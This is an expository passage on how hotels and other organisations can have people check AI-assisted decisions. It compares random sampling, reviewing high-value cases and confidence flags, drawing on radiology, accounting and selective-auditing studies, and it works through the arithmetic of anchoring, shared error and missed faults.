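The software-first radiologists also agreed with one another more often. Fogliato and colleagues measured this with *kappa*, which counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

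kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.55 in the software-first group and 0.49 in the group that answered first. Both groups reported a finding as present about 14% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 76% of findings, because both would usually say a finding was absent. The kappas therefore correspond to agreement on roughly 89% and 88% of findings.

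People may agree more because their random errors are smaller, or because they all make the same error. Suppose several managers price the same room. Their own prices are right on average, but each typically misses by $20, independently of the others. They then give the software's price either a high or a low weight.

| Weight on the software's price | Typical spread between managers | Average price if the software is right | Average price if the software is $30 too high |
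|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $4 | Right | $24 too high |
| 0.5 | $10 | Right | $15 too high |

At a weight of 0.8, the managers' prices are $4 apart whether the software is right or wrong, so the chain cannot use the spread to detect a software error. Shared errors also do more damage across a chain than independent ones. If 20 hotels each make an independent error of about $10, the high and low prices partly cancel out, and the average error is only about $2. If the software pushes all 20 hotels $24 too high, the average error is the full $24.

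The X-ray study offers weak evidence of shared error. When the software was wrong about findings on which radiologists usually agree, the software-first group was right slightly less often than the other group, but its members agreed with one another at least as much (a kappa of 0.37 compared with 0.35). These differences are too small to establish much, but they illustrate why a chain should not treat agreement among its managers as proof that their prices are good.

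### Pricing a random sample

A hotel can reduce the cost by asking for an own price on only some rooms. Suppose it picks 15 of the 300 at random each day and hides both the recommended price and the current rate. At 30 seconds each, these take 7.5 minutes. If 10% of the software's prices are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

The manager still has to notice the fault. If the manager notices half of the faulty prices, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. If the manager also objects to one in 20 correct prices, they would average 0.75 real catches and about 0.7 false alarms a day. The hotel would need someone to investigate each objection before changing the price or blaming the software.

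The sample also leaves 285 prices unchecked, and on average 28.5 of those are faulty. It is therefore mainly useful for showing how often the software goes wrong and for finding recurring faults. A fault that affects 1% of prices has a 14% chance of appearing in one day's sample and a 78% chance of appearing in ten days' samples. Sampling would work for finding a type of room that the software regularly overprices, but it would probably miss a one-off error, such as a single room on sale for a penny.

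*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to allocate people's limited time in AI-assisted decisions, similarly proposes that people fully review a random fraction of cases, and that they give their judgment before seeing the AI's reasons.

American mortgage lenders that use software to value homes must already carry out "random sample testing and reviews", under a rule described in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. According to National Mortgage News, the rule lets each institution design its own procedures to suit its size and risks. A lender could therefore have reviewers value the sampled homes without seeing the software's figure, or ask them whether that figure looks reasonable. The second method would be quicker but would leave the reviewers open to anchoring.

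### Pricing only the most important rooms

The manager could instead spend the 7.5 minutes on the 15 rates that bring in the most money. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this kind of rule for accountants. They would record their own estimate before seeing a language model's answer, but only for material judgments, meaning those large enough to matter to the accounts. They would also record their main evidence and how confident they were. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make accountants stick to a wrong first estimate.

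This approach protects the most revenue per minute, but it may apply the check where people need it least. The urgent findings in the X-ray study suggest that anchoring may be weaker on New Year's Eve than on an ordinary Tuesday in March, when this rule would leave pricing to the software.

The hotel also has to choose the important rooms without using the recommended price. If it reviewed only rooms with recommended prices above $300, it would miss a suite that the software had mistakenly priced at $30. Choosing by last year's revenue or room type would be safer.

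### Pricing when a warning appears

A third option is to ask the manager for a price only when a warning flag suggests that the software may be wrong. The flag could come from the software's uncertainty, an unusually large price change or a second program. To save time, it has to appear before the manager does any work, so it can't depend on a large gap between the manager's price and the software's.

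*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a simple model of when a flag is worthwhile. Of 25 equally common types of case, the AI always solves 20 and always fails on the other five, its blind spots. A person can work on a case independently before the answers are combined, but the model deducts 0.06 of a correct answer each time. It assumes that the final answer is right whenever either the person or the AI is right.

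Independent work therefore helps only if the person can solve enough of the AI's blind spots. Someone who can solve one of the five adds 1/25, or 0.04, which is less than the 0.06 that independent work loses. Someone who can solve two adds 0.08.

In Heydari's model, people who rely on the AI learn only the types of case that it already handles, while people who work independently can also learn its blind spots. After 30 cases, people who started with the same knowledge can solve 62% of cases alone if they relied on the AI and 69% if they worked independently. Even when both groups have practised until they can solve 68% alone, the group that relied on the AI can still solve only one blind spot, while the other can solve 2.7 on average. A manager who only approved prices might similarly learn a great deal about ordinary weekends and little about the events that the software prices wrongly.

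The table shows the value of the next case for these two equally accurate groups, measured in correct answers minus the cost of effort.

| How they handle the next case | After relying on the AI | After working independently |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's answer | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Work independently on every case | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| Work only when flagged: flag catches 60% of blind spots and wrongly flags 40% of other cases | 0.798 | 0.839 |
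| Work only when flagged: flag catches 80% and wrongly flags 20% | 0.813 | 0.868 |

Using a flag is better than working independently on every case when the effort it saves is worth more than the correct answers it loses. For the group that had worked independently, the better flag saves effort worth 0.041 and loses correct answers worth 0.022. The weaker flag saves 0.034 but loses 0.043, so that group does better by working on every case. For the group that had relied on the AI, both flags are better than working on every case, but the weaker one is slightly worse than using the AI's answer.

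These results are calculated from assumptions, not measured in people. Heydari assumes that the flag takes no effort and that relying on the AI teaches people nothing about its blind spots. The assumption that people always keep a correct answer is also generous, since they sometimes abandon one after seeing wrong advice. Earlier work changed which of the two unflagged methods was the better next step in 23 of the 135 combinations of effort and learning rates that Heydari tried.

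A mammography trial that Heydari describes tested a related way to save work, in which software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination. This cut the reading workload by 44.3% compared with having two radiologists read everything without software, and the cancer detection rate was similar. But the radiologists also used the software to find cancers, so the trial is better evidence for using software to direct people's effort than for hiding the software's answer.

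A flag may not need much detail. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people did about as well with one of three signals, such as "likely false" or "uncertain", as with the AI's exact probability. Combining people's own assessments with the AI's would barely have improved the best design, which let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that if a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced the GPT-4o they had used, the best design would still send some cases to people but would be hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. However, a hotel manager may have just spoken to the wedding party, whereas fact-checkers recruited online seldom know anything special about a claim.

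Errors the software makes with high confidence are the hardest for a flag to catch, and a hotel that reviews only flagged prices will never find out how many errors it misses. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a flag with random checks. An auditor reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. When the random checks find errors, the threshold rises and the auditor reviews more decisions.

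Suppose a hotel checks 5% of unflagged prices and is willing to let 20% of the software's errors escape review. Each error found in a random check represents about 20 among the unflagged prices, so the method gives it 20 times the weight. Such an error raises the threshold 75 times as far as an error among the flagged prices lowers it. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review approaches the chosen limit as errors accumulate, even if the confidence scores are poor. If the flags are poor, the hotel therefore reviews more prices rather than missing more errors.

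The proof assumes that the auditor corrects every error they review. If the method sent a manager 80% of the faulty prices and the manager noticed only half of those, the manager would correct 40% of all faulty prices. The other 60% would reach guests, three times as many as the hotel had meant to allow.
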